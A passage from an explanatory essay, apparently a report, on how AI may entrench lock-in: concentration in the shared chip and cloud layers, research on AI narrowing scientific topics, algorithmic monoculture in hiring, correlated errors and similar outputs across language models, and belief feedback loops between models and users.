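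The shares may also change because of the closure that the index is trying to measure. If high switching costs draw more work into the cloud service until it carries 0.8 of the traffic, the true index falls to about 0.30. An analyst who still used last year's shares would report 0.39. (Bellanca argues separately that closure can outlast its causes.)

His most important warning is that weighting assets by traffic can hide a bottleneck. Suppose two interchangeable models each carry 45 percent of the traffic and have a corrected concentration of 0.2, while a login service carries the other 10 percent and has a concentration of 0.9. The index is 0.73, which looks safe. If either model disappeared, the other could take over and perhaps 10 percent of the work would be lost, but losing the login service would stop everything. Weighting each asset by the work that would be lost without it lowers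 the index to 0.22.

The example may not be far-fetched, given that the CMA has singled out identity management as an obstacle to switching clouds. But the result depends heavily on judgement. Bellanca offers no estimates for any real system, and two experts could reasonably give the same cloud contract a corrected concentration of 0.5 or 0.8. The index is more useful for identifying which asset to examine than for ranking countries.

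A new technology can reduce contestability even if every older system stays as open as before. Suppose a city's older computer systems score 0.7 for contestability, and the city then sends half of its work through an AI service with a corrected concentration of 0.8. The city's score falls to 0.45. Bellanca suggests that AI reduces contestability in this way because it creates new assets that everybody needs, such as specialised chips and access to large models.

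### Competition on a shared base

If every model needs the same chips and cloud services, competition among model companies protects customers from overcharging by any one of those companies, but not from a price rise by their shared supplier. Suppose three model companies buy computing from the same supplier. Each spends $6 on computing and $2 on everything else to produce a week's schedules for a hospital, and competition keeps the price at $8. If one company asks for $10, the hospital can switch to another. But if the supplier raises its charge to $9, all three companies have to charge $11, and the hospital gains nothing by switching.

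Choice among models is still worth having, because the three may make different mistakes and a hospital can leave a vendor that treats it badly. Large model companies can also develop alternatives to the layers beneath them. Google and Amazon designed their own chips because they had the money and the motive to reduce their dependence on Nvidia. Fierce competition among model companies could make this harder if it left them too little profit to pay for alternatives.

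Even these alternatives can share a supplier, so whether one is independent depends on the event it is supposed to protect against. A model company that moves from Nvidia's chips to Google's gains a second designer, but TSMC makes both. The move would help if Nvidia raised its prices, but not if an earthquake stopped TSMC's factories.

The owners of the lower layers also compete in the upper ones. The CMA described Microsoft, AWS and Google as strong at every level from AI chips in data centres to AI services, partly through partnerships with model developers. A cloud owner with a stake in one model could disadvantage rival developers that rent its machines. The CMA's finding on Microsoft's software licences shows that an owner of an important product may charge its rivals more than its own customers. The CMA did not find that any cloud provider had done the same to a rival AI developer.

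The layers also change at different speeds. Over the 30 years that one gas plant runs, a data centre owner might buy six generations of servers and sign two 15-year electricity contracts. At the pace Epoch AI measured, the lead among models would change more than 200 times in that period. Someone who watched only the models would think the whole system was more open than it is, because there are very few chances to change the power supply.

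The evidence suggests that the model is likely to be the easiest part for the twelve hospitals to replace, and the cloud contract and login system among the hardest. A second scheduling vendor would protect the hospitals from a price rise by the first, but not from an AWS outage if both vendors ran on AWS. The council should therefore find out which cloud provider each vendor uses before paying for both.

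## Is AI narrowing what scientists study?

Many of the alternatives a society may need later, such as a different kind of battery or a treatment for a disease that is rare today, have to come from research. If AI leads scientists to study fewer subjects, people decades from now could have fewer viable options, even if every scientist becomes more productive.

The fullest evidence on this comes from *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which *Nature* later accepted. It covers 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It excludes computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop AI methods rather than apply them.

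A language model used titles and abstracts to class 310,957 papers, or 0.75 percent, as using AI. Experts labelled 1,320 papers by hand to check the model, and its F1 score was 0.875. This score combines the share of flagged papers that used AI with the share of AI papers that the model found, and a perfect score is 1. AI papers are so rare that even a small error rate matters. If the model wrongly flagged 0.2 percent of the other papers, about 82,000 of the flagged papers would not be AI papers. Such errors would probably hide a difference between AI papers and other papers rather than create one.

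### Measuring the breadth of research

Hao and colleagues used software that turns each paper into a list of 768 numbers, which act as coordinates. Papers on similar subjects get similar coordinates, so they lie close together. The researchers drew 1,000 papers at random and averaged their positions to find the centre. The *knowledge extent* of the sample is the distance from the centre to the furthest paper:

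KE = max ‖**p**ᵢ − **c**‖

Here **p**ᵢ is the position of paper *i* and **c** is the centre. Hao and colleagues call this the "diameter" of the sample, though strictly it is a radius. In each field they drew 1,000 samples of AI papers and 1,000 of other papers. The samples had to be the same size because a larger one would tend to extend further from the centre.

The median knowledge extent was 4.63 percent smaller for AI papers than for non-AI papers. It was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70 percent of over 200 sub-fields. Knowledge extent is a distance, and the figure compares it across two groups of papers rather than measuring a change in science over time. The paper's abstract describes the result as a shrinking of the volume of topics studied, but it does not show that scientists have dropped one topic in twenty. The difference is also small, and nobody knows how many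 lost research questions it represents.

A maximum depends on a single paper, so other measures of breadth can give a different answer. Suppose five papers lie along a line, with their centre at 4:

| | Positions | Furthest from centre | Average distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 | 6 | 2.4 |
| Sample B | 0, 0, 4, 8, 8 | 4 | 3.2 |

Sample A is broader if we compare maximums, but sample B is broader if we compare averages. Hao and colleagues partly address this concern by using a second measure, entropy, and found that AI papers were also spread less evenly across their fields.

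They then measured how often later papers that cite the same original also cite one another. Ten such papers form 45 pairs, and in each pair the newer paper could cite the older one. The share of pairs in which it does, called *follow-on engagement*, was 22 percent lower for AI papers. If nine of the 45 pairs were linked for an ordinary paper, about seven would be linked for an AI paper. Hao and colleagues conclude that researchers are crowding around popular AI papers without building on one another's work.

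A more benign explanation is that geologists and cancer researchers, for example, may cite the same image-recognition paper because both use the method, but have no reason to cite each other. This fits Hao and colleagues' own finding that the papers citing an AI paper covered 3.46 percent more ground than those citing an ordinary one.

### Why scientists might crowd together

Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. These figures greatly overstate what a scientist gains by adopting AI, because someone who writes many papers is more likely to use AI in at least one of them. If a random 0.75 percent of papers used AI, a scientist with ten papers would have a 7 percent chance of having used it at least once, and a scientist with a hundred would have a 53 percent chance.

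Hao and colleagues also compared scientists whose early careers looked alike. By their tenth year, those who took up AI in their third year had about 24 percent more citations a year than those who never did. In a similar comparison, those who took up AI had about 10 percent more papers. That is still a good reason for an ambitious scientist to choose a question that AI can help with. As in March's account of exploration and exploitation, a choice that benefits each person may leave the group with less variety.

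The proposed cause of the narrowing is that AI needs many examples to learn from, so it is easier to use on questions where scientists have already collected plenty of data. Software that predicts the shapes of proteins, for instance, learned from structures that laboratories had worked out over decades. Hao and colleagues worry that scientists will neglect questions with little data, such as those about the origins of natural phenomena.

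To test this, they counted how often papers on each topic used words like "data" and "dataset". The correlation with the share of AI papers was 0.24 up to 2014, 0.36 from 2015 to 2022 and 0.43 since 2023. They also tested whether AI use followed a topic's earlier citations, its originality or the priorities of funding agencies, and found correlations below 0.1. Finally, they argued that AI papers do not simply belong to separate topics, because non-AI papers cite them more often than other AI papers do. This is weak evidence, since over 99 percent of all papers are non-AI.

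Data availability is therefore the best supported of these explanations, but a correlation of 0.43 accounts for only about 18 percent of the variation between topics. The narrowing also persisted when the researchers compared topics with similar amounts of data. Either something else contributes, or the word count is a poor measure of how much usable data a topic has.

### Can science stay broad if AI papers are narrow?

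A field may stay as broad as before even if its AI papers cover few topics. Suppose scientists publish ten papers a year on each of ten topics, and AI then makes 40 papers possible on the two topics with the most data. These may be extra papers, which would leave the other eight topics with ten papers each, or they may replace papers that the same scientists would have written on those eight topics.

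| | Papers on each data-rich topic | Papers on each other topic | Effective number of topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 10 | 10.0 |
| AI papers are extra | 30 | 10 | 7.5 |
| AI papers replace others | 30 | 5 | 5.0 |

The last two rows include the same AI papers. If these papers are additional to existing research, the effective number of topics falls even though no topic loses any papers. If they replace other papers, eight topics lose half their research. Comparing AI papers with non-AI papers doesn't show which has happened. To find out, researchers would have to follow scientists who adopt AI, record which topics they leave, and check whether anyone else takes up those topics.

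AI research makes up only 0.75 percent of papers, so it can hardly have narrowed the natural sciences much so far. But its share is growing fast, so any displacement could matter much more in future. Most of the 45 years studied came before large language models. Hao and colleagues repeated their analysis on 4.8 million papers published since 2023 and found the same pattern, but they call these results preliminary. Their method also misses scientists who ask a chatbot for ideas and don't mention it. They say they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

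The value of breadth is also unclear. Across sub-fields, Hao and colleagues found almost no link between breadth and either citations or *disruption*, a score that is high when later papers cite a work without citing what it built on. They take this to mean that breadth does no harm, though the same evidence shows no measurable benefit either. But a neglected topic may be valuable mainly because it could be needed later. Research on a rare virus attracts few citations until the virus spreads, so citations before an outbreak are a poor guide to the research's value.

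### Later studies

*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) supports Hao and colleagues' finding with a different method. The team classified 227 million works from 46 fields, including the social sciences and humanities, and measured the share of research that fell within its five most common topics. In most fields, that share was about 20 percentage points higher for works using AI. However, both teams used the OpenAlex database, so any faults in how it sorts papers would affect both results.

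Both teams also relied on abstracts. Castro-Torres and colleagues searched about 348,000 papers from the journal *PLOS ONE* and found AI methods in 7.6 percent of the full texts but 2.1 percent of the abstracts. Some of the difference may come from papers wrongly flagged as using AI, since they did not check for such errors in the full texts. But if scientists mention AI in the abstract mainly when it is the point of the paper, the papers missed by searching abstracts may cover a wider range of subjects.

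*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) reports results that seem to contradict both studies. Among 1.1 million papers, those using AI were 16.1 percentage points more likely to be in the top tenth for unusual combinations of cited journals, and 5.0 points more likely to be in the top tenth for introducing new phrases. Papers that applied an existing AI tool did best on journal combinations, but their advantage on new phrases was only 2.3 points, compared with 10.2 points for papers that adapted an AI model to their own problem.

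Ding and colleagues warn that the result on combinations may partly, perhaps largely, reflect how papers cite their methods. A biologist who uses image recognition has to cite both computer science and biology, which makes the reference list unusual whether or not the idea is new. Shared methods could also exaggerate the narrowing in the other two studies, because papers on different diseases may look alike when both describe a neural network and cite the same computer scientists.

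The findings could also all be true, because papers can each be original without making a field more varied. If a hundred biologists each apply image recognition to photographs of cells, each paper combines two distant fields, but the hundred papers are similar.

There is less evidence on language models. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that their use first widened the range of research and later narrowed it in medicine. The study measured papers' average distance from their field's centre, so its result does not depend on one outlying paper. Ding and colleagues also cite evidence that AI-assisted proposals to the US National Institutes of Health won funding more often than others but were less distinctive.

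The effect may change as AI improves. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes two models by the economist Joshua Gans, in which AI fills gaps between things scientists already know. Weak or moderate AI makes familiar subjects easier to study, so scientists do more incremental work. Once AI is capable enough, they turn to more novel questions. The paper also mentions evidence that AI directed attention to less-explored areas in specific settings. If Gans is right, decades of papers that used much weaker AI are a poor guide to what scientists will do with current systems.

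### The range of ideas within AI

AI research may itself have narrowed. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) measured the variety of topics in about 100,000 AI papers from a public archive of preprints. Variety grew from the late 2000s, then levelled off and began to fall from the mid-2010s, although the number of papers was rising fast. Research was concentrating on deep learning, which trains networks with many layers of artificial neurons on large amounts of data. The OECD's *Is there a narrowing of AI research?* summarises these results.

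In 2020 a fifth of AI papers had at least one author from a company. These papers covered a narrower range of topics than academic ones and were cited more. Research at several leading universities, including MIT and Stanford, was also less varied than their size would suggest. The OECD essay points out that the study cannot show that companies caused the narrowing, and that concentrating on deep learning may have saved researchers from dead ends. The successes of deep learning since then make the second point more plausible, but they do not show what other methods could have achieved with the same money. No comparable measurement seems to exist for the years since.

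In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is deep learning. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors handled the calculations badly, and the popular programming languages of the time, LISP and Prolog, suited a rival approach based on logical rules.

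Neural networks became practical after researchers in the 2000s began to train them on graphics chips developed for video games and animation. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a system to recognise cats. A year later, researchers did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

Chip designers now build for deep learning, which makes it cheaper to use and puts other approaches at a greater disadvantage. Hooker's example is the *capsule network*, an alternative design for recognising images, which ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on AI chips. She admits that it is hard to tell whether such an idea would have succeeded on other hardware. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies her argument to transformers, the design behind most language models. It warns that chips built for transformers could sideline text diffusion, which refines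 a whole passage in steps instead of writing it word by word. The paper does not show that this is happening, and Google demonstrated a text-diffusion model in May 2025.

Neural networks also show that a neglected scientific idea can come back. Anyone could still read the papers on them decades later, whereas the hospital clerk's knowledge was lost when she retired. But reviving the idea also took researchers who had kept working on it and chips that the games industry had paid for.

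### Does AI make old frameworks harder to leave?

Few scientists may adopt a new framework for explaining nature, even if it is better than the current one, because they would have to give up productive work to learn it. Mabrok (2026) argues in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* that AI could increase how much they would give up by making them more productive within the current framework.

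Suppose a physicist publishes two papers a year and would need five years without publishing to master a new framework. She would give up ten papers by switching. If AI doubles her output in the old framework, she would give up twenty. But if AI also halves the time she needs to learn the new one, the number falls back to ten. The argument that AI discourages switching therefore depends on whether AI helps more with familiar frameworks than with unfamiliar ones. That seems likely at first, since a new framework has few worked examples for an AI system to learn from.

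Mabrok asserts that the overwhelming majority of AI research in science reinforces existing frameworks, but he gives no count. Two measured results weakly support this claim. Hao and colleagues found that AI papers had lower disruption scores, which suggests that they mostly develop existing lines of work. Castro-Torres and colleagues found that between a third and a half of AI works also reported linear models, a long-established statistical method, compared with about a quarter of works using other methods. However, many AI researchers run a linear model only as a baseline for their results.

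Mabrok also argues that AI might help scientists escape, because the texts AI systems learn from include abandoned theories as well as successful ones, and a system has no career to protect. He describes how the engineer Haithem Taha built a new theory of aircraft lift on a nineteenth-century principle of mechanics that the pioneers of flight had never applied to the problem. Taha spent years reading the history of mechanics before he saw the connection. An AI system could search for such connections much faster, if scientists asked it to. But a system trained on published research also learns researchers' judgements about which ideas are worth pursuing, so it may rank an unfashionable theory as low as they did.

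## Do AI tools make people's choices and products more alike?

Two scientists who ask the same AI system which theory to pursue may get the same advice, and so may two employers who ask it whom to hire. Computer scientists use the term *algorithmic monoculture* for many decision-makers relying on one algorithm. One danger is that they all fail together, as companies did in the cloud outages. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, found that sharing an algorithm can also make decisions worse on average even when nothing breaks.

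### How a better algorithm can leave everyone worse off

Suppose two hospitals each want to hire one surgeon from the same three applicants, and only the best applicant would be much use to either. A coin toss decides which hospital hires first. That hospital takes its top-ranked applicant, and the other takes whichever remaining applicant it ranks higher. Each hospital can use its own recruiters, who put the best applicant first 57 percent of the time, or an algorithm that does so 60 percent of the time. The two teams of recruiters make independent mistakes, but the algorithm gives both hospitals the same ranking.

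Kleinberg and Raghavan often use the *Mallows model*, in which a ranking becomes less likely with each pair of applicants it puts in the wrong order. In that model, the hospitals' chances of hiring the best applicant are:

| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their own recruiters | 44.2% | 44.2% |
| Only hospital 1 uses the algorithm | 46.3% | 43.1% |
| Both use the algorithm | 43.8% | 43.8% |

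Each hospital does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it. Both then have a slightly worse chance than they had at the start.

The loss comes from the hospital that hires second. If the first hospital overlooks the best applicant, the second can still hire her. It does so 73 percent of the time when the hospitals use independent recruiters, but only 69 percent of the time when they use the same algorithm, because the second hospital then has the same faulty ranking. This loss outweighs the benefit of the first hospital being right more often.

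Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that in the Mallows model, however good the recruiters are, some more accurate algorithm will produce this trap. But the range of accuracy that produces it can be narrow. In the hospital example, the algorithm must rank the best applicant first about 59 to 62 percent of the time. If it is less accurate, at least one hospital does better by keeping its recruiters, and if it is more accurate, both gain from sharing it. The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own numerical examples are also small. With three firms, the average value of a hire falls from 0.552 to 0.551, and in another case the total falls by about 4 percent. They can construct much worse cases, but in one standard model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference.

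Raghavan has since argued, with Brian Hedden, that critics exaggerate the harm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), they consider the fear that one algorithm will shut some applicants out of every job. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without a job whether or not the employers share an algorithm, though sharing one may change who those ten are.

They add that a single algorithm could average the judgements of many separate ones. In their simulations, this combined algorithm chose better applicants than the separate ones, because every decision drew on all the information. This approach may be impractical, since somebody would still have to collect every recruiter's opinion, which is the work the algorithm was meant to avoid.

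Employers can also respond to one another. If all employers use the same ranking, one can gain by looking for good applicants whom the ranking undervalues. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) shows that results can improve greatly when firms plan around a shared ranking instead of just following it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper bound on the loss from monoculture in one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there. These results suggest that a catastrophe in hiring is unlikely, but they depend on employers having information besides the shared ranking.

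### Do different models give different answers?

Using a different algorithm from its neighbour's makes a hospital more independent only if the two algorithms make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. On a second set of questions with more options, answered by 349 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

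Some agreement above chance is expected, because people who get a question wrong also tend to choose the same tempting answers. Stronger evidence is that more accurate models had more of their errors in common, even when they came from different companies. If a hospital uses one model to check another and investigates only when they disagree, it will miss more than half of the mistakes that both make. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but a second model may be less help in catching those that remain.

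Kim and colleagues also simulated up to 20 firms that each chose a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants in its ranking. With 20 firms, independent rankings would have left 0.3 percent of applicants without any interview, while the language models' rankings left about 20 percent without one. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, since every firm had the same job description. The total number of interviews was the same in both cases, but with the language models they went to fewer people.

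Accurate models should mostly agree on a multiple-choice question, which has one right answer, but a request for a story or a slogan has many good answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests of the kind people send to chatbots and collected 50 answers to each from 25 models. They turned each answer into coordinates, as Hao and colleagues did with scientific papers, and scored how similar the answers were. Identical answers score 1, and answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

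In 79 percent of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two models replied with exactly the same nine words, beginning "Empower Your Journey". (Both belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, so this coincidence says little about models from rival companies.)

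Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that two answers to the same request will score highly for similarity just because they share a subject, length and tone. From the original answers, they picked out pairs that expressed different ideas. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61 percent of all same-request pairs scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. That share is two to three times as high, so some convergence remains, but much less than a comparison with unrelated answers suggests.

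The two teams also disagree about the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues described two clusters of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 90 percent of the original answers they had, which came from 43 models, mentioned a river and only 3 percent mentioned weaving. In a new test of 15 more recent models, 81 percent of answers mentioned a river. The answers therefore contained one dominant idea and many rare ones. Time also produced some of the least varied answers among the twelve subjects Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

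People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may only be copying a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but suspected that language models had written most of them. Wenger and Kenett, cited by Kim and colleagues, did compare models with people, and found that language models' answers on creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did.

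Users can get more varied answers by changing the request. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to avoid whatever most language models would say, the most common idea's share fell from 48 percent of the answers the researchers could classify to about 35 percent. The models gave less common ideas more often, but the number of different ideas did not clearly increase.

### Writing with AI

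People can reject or rewrite what a chatbot suggests, so their work need not become as uniform as its answers. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants in total and found that people's ideas were still less diverse when they used AI, by 0.86 standard deviations, a large effect by the usual conventions.

How much AI reduces diversity varies greatly with the task and the measure. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared product ideas from people with ideas from AI alone in five datasets. The AI ideas were less diverse in all five, but the gap ranged from 0.38 to 5.5 standard deviations. Moon, Green and Kushlev found that each human essay added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as an essay by GPT-4, according to *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026). These comparisons show what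 would happen if AI replaced people, but they overstate the effect on people who use AI for part of the work.

Which part of the work the AI does matters a great deal. In a preregistered experiment, Dong and Yakura (2026, *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*) asked native and non-native speakers of English to write metaphors. One group worked alone, a second received both a metaphor and an explanation of it from an AI system, and a third invented their own metaphors and received AI help only with the explanation. Dong and Yakura then measured how close each metaphor was to the average of the others in its group, so a higher number means less variety.

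| | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI suggested the metaphor | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI helped with the explanation only | 0.426 | 0.409 |

The metaphors became more alike when the AI suggested them, but people's own metaphors did not become detectably more alike. Non-native speakers produced more varied metaphors than native speakers when they worked alone. With AI suggestions, the measured advantage was close to zero. Dong and Yakura fairly describe it as undetectable, since the experiment could not establish that the gap had shrunk.

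When Dong and Yakura compared the metaphors together with their explanations, the texts of the third group, which had help with the explanation, were also more alike than those of people who had worked alone. The wording converged, although the ideas stayed varied. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reports a similar finding by Sourati and colleagues, who studied 880,000 texts. Language models left the core content the same but made the writing more uniform and less complex.

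Independent judges gave higher creativity ratings to the metaphors that people wrote with AI suggestions. Doshi and Hauser had earlier found that AI suggestions also made short stories better individually but more alike as a group. Writers are therefore in much the same position as the two hospitals. Each writer gains by using the tool, but the whole collection becomes less varied, and no single writer has a reason to prevent that. A publisher who wanted variety could ask writers to send in their own ideas before they open a chatbot.

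Dong and Yakura also tested whether AI could replace the variety that people bring. They gave three language models the age, education, first language and other details of each participant, and asked the models to write as that person. The best model reached only 75 percent of the diversity of people working without AI. Raising the models' randomness increased diversity up to a point, but the only setting that increased it further also turned about one word in seven into gibberish.

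### Roads and code libraries

These experiments measure what people produce with an AI system's help, so they do not show that the same people's work would remain less varied if the system were taken away. Less variety today is therefore weak evidence that a society has lost viable paths.

*The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) simulated traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome with different shares of drivers following a navigation app. As more drivers used one, they collectively took fewer routes. In light traffic this mostly did no harm, and carbon dioxide emissions fell almost in proportion to the number of users. In heavy traffic the effect on emissions depended on how many drivers used the app, and when all of them did, traffic and emissions concentrated on fewer roads.

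However, the unused roads are still there. If the app's owner changed how the app chose routes, or drivers switched it off, traffic could spread out again the next morning. Residents of the busy roads have a real complaint, but the city has lost hardly any options.

Software is different because it needs continual maintenance. Programmers build on *libraries*, collections of ready-made code, and volunteers or companies may stop updating a library that few people use. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) found that language models systematically prefer certain libraries and languages. It warns that they may overlook newer libraries that are faster or safer, which could make a few already popular ones even more dominant.

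Suppose 60 of 100 existing projects use library A and 40 use library B. If a coding assistant chose each library in proportion to its past use, A's share would stay at about 60 percent. If it instead chooses A for 80 of the next 100 projects, A's share rises to 70 percent, and the next assistant is trained on code in which A is even more common. This is a form of increasing returns, and it can happen even if no programmer prefers A. Library B becomes hard to revive once its maintainers leave.

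The study suggests this loop as a possibility but does not measure it. To measure it, researchers would have to follow new libraries over several years and check whether good ones now gain users more slowly than they did before coding assistants. They would also have to account for an offsetting benefit, since an assistant that can translate code from one library to another makes it easier to leave a popular one.

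### Learning less about the alternatives

Monoculture may also affect later choices by reducing what people learn, which Hedden and Raghavan consider the most compelling objection to monoculture. They simulated 1,000 people who choose one after another between two options, each picking the one with the better record so far. In one version everyone sees the same record, and in the other people are split into groups that see only their own group's results.

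As in the earlier example of a hundred hospitals, early bad luck can make everyone abandon the better option if they share one record, but if they are split into separate groups, some groups are likely to keep using it. Hedden and Raghavan combined all the results at the end and found that they pointed to the better option more often when there were more groups. They also prove that separate groups do better whenever the process goes on for long enough.

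A society cannot easily change course if nobody has kept evidence that the other options work. A little experimentation may be enough to preserve that evidence, though. Google and Netflix already show some users results that do not look best, to learn more about those results. A small number of people who ignore the recommendation, or whose tastes differ, can provide enough information for everyone else. Hiring also requires some experimentation, because two hospitals cannot employ the same surgeon full-time. In Hedden and Raghavan's hiring simulations, separate algorithms still did better than an equally good shared one, but an algorithm that pooled all the initial information did about as well as the separate ones.

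### A loop between models and beliefs

Beliefs could narrow in a similar way if language models learn from people and people then learn from the models. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that this loop could entrench false beliefs across a whole population. They define lock-in as an idea becoming dominant and persistent while its alternatives fade.

In their model, 100 people and one AI system try to estimate a quantity. Each person keeps making noisy but honest measurements. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result, which each person treats as new evidence, although it partly consists of what they told the AI earlier. People therefore count their own evidence twice and become overconfident. The AI then learns from these beliefs and passes them on again.

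The outcome depends on trust. If the AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂, one trip around the loop multiplies confidence by

100 × λ₁ × λ₂

If both weights are 0.08, the product is 0.64, so old evidence fades and everyone eventually reaches the truth. If both are 0.12, the product is 1.44, and after ten trips a piece of early evidence counts for about 38 times as much as it should. New measurements arrive at a steady rate, so they cannot outweigh the early evidence, and the group becomes certain of whatever its first few measurements suggested. The outcome changes when the product passes 1.

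Qiu and colleagues point out that a large population doesn't automatically pass this threshold. Even tiny weights would seem to be enough with a hundred million users, but people tend to give each voice less weight as a group grows. The model also assumes that nobody notices the double counting. If users treated a chatbot's opinion as a summary of what people like them already thought, the loop would lose its effect.

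Qiu and colleagues then simulated the process with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. Each copy held a view on a controversial topic from an online debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In every round it consulted an "authority", another copy of the same model that had read everyone's views. On all four topics the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. On one topic, the copies began in two opposing camps and held almost identical opinions after 200 rounds. This shows that the loop can work in ordinary language. But the researchers told the copies how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence, so the result is weak evidence of how often people would behave this way.

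Their real-world data came from WildChat, a collection of conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a separate website over about a year. The team extracted the concepts people wrote about and focused on those related to morality, politics or religion. The variety of these concepts fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5.

The team also looked at three dates when the website switched to a new version of a model. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden change in the trend on those dates would suggest that the new version was responsible. By the team's main measure, the trend turned downwards on all three dates. Among the most active 1 percent of users, all six measures of variety also fell after new versions arrived, but only two of the falls were statistically significant.

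Even if the new versions did cause these drops, the feedback loop might not be the reason. A new version differs from the old one in ability and style, as well as in what it has learned from users, and people may respond by bringing it different tasks. Someone who starts using a chatbot mainly for spreadsheets will mention fewer moral concepts without changing any moral belief. Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why the drops occurred and call the evidence preliminary. They suggest randomised trials, for example with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for only some users. A trial would need to keep measuring people's beliefs after the alteration stopped, because a change counts as lock-in only if it lasts.

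### When AI widens the range

AI can also show people options they had never considered. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) examines more than 5.8 million moves by professional players of the board game Go between 1950 and 2021. After AI programs became better than any human, professionals made better decisions. They also played moves that nobody had played before more often, and these new moves became more closely associated with good play.

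Professionals are not allowed to consult a program during a tournament game, so these moves reflect what they had learned. That makes the study better evidence about people's lasting abilities than an experiment where AI is still making suggestions. Copying one fashionable opening would not explain the result, because a move counts as new only the first time it is played. But the count of new moves does not show whether players' styles became more or less alike.

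Go differs from writing in two ways that probably help players find new moves. The strongest programs learned largely by playing against themselves, so they could find good moves outside human tradition, whereas language models learn mostly from what people have written. Go also has a clear winner, so a player can test whether a strange move works, while a writer can judge a strange metaphor only by other people's reactions.

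Language models may still increase variety when they remove an obstacle. In Dong and Yakura's experiment, non-native speakers in the two AI groups could work in their own language and have the AI translate the result, and 84 of the 228 did so. Their metaphors were slightly more varied than those of non-native speakers who worked in English, with an average similarity of 0.421 compared with 0.427. Native speakers scored 0.442. Participants chose which language to work in, so the difference may come from who chose to use translation. If translation did cause it, the tool would let people contribute ideas that they might never have had in English.

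## When does a narrowing become irreversible?

Drivers who stop using a navigation app can spread across the city's roads again the next morning, but a hospital cannot recover what a clerk knew once she has retired without a replacement. In many cases between these two, people could go back but don't. In the simplest of these, everyone able to make the change would lose more by switching than they expect to gain.

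Suppose that in year eight the council pays its scheduling vendor $8 million a year. A rival offers the same service for $5 million, but moving all twelve hospitals would cost $20 million. The council would save $30 million in fees over ten years, so it should switch. If it thinks the rival has only a 60 percent chance of making the system work, the expected saving drops to $18 million, which is less than the cost of moving, so it should stay. Councillors who consider only the four years until the next election would also stay, because they would count only $12 million in savings.

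The condition can therefore hold for one group but not another. A national government that plans further ahead might pay for a move that the council would refuse, so an observer has to consider everyone with the power to act before calling the city stuck. Even if none of them would pay for it now, a cheaper rival could appear next year.

Some arrangements last only because nobody wants to leave them. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) derives what it calls the "irreversibility of automation": once an AI system does a job more cheaply than a worker, after allowing for risk, a firm that minimises its costs never gives the job back. The proof assumes that switching costs are negligible and that the worker's costs and the firm's constraints stay fixed. Such a firm could still rehire the worker but has no reason to, so it hasn't lost the option. According to the paper, new regulation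 or better-trained workers could change the firm's choice.

### When everyone would gain but nobody moves

People can also stay with a system they would all like to leave. Suppose the twelve hospitals are independent, and each gains half a point for every other hospital on the same system, because they can share beds. A new system would give each hospital two extra points, but switching would take away one point.

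| Other hospitals already on the new system | Value of staying | Value of switching |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 6.5 |

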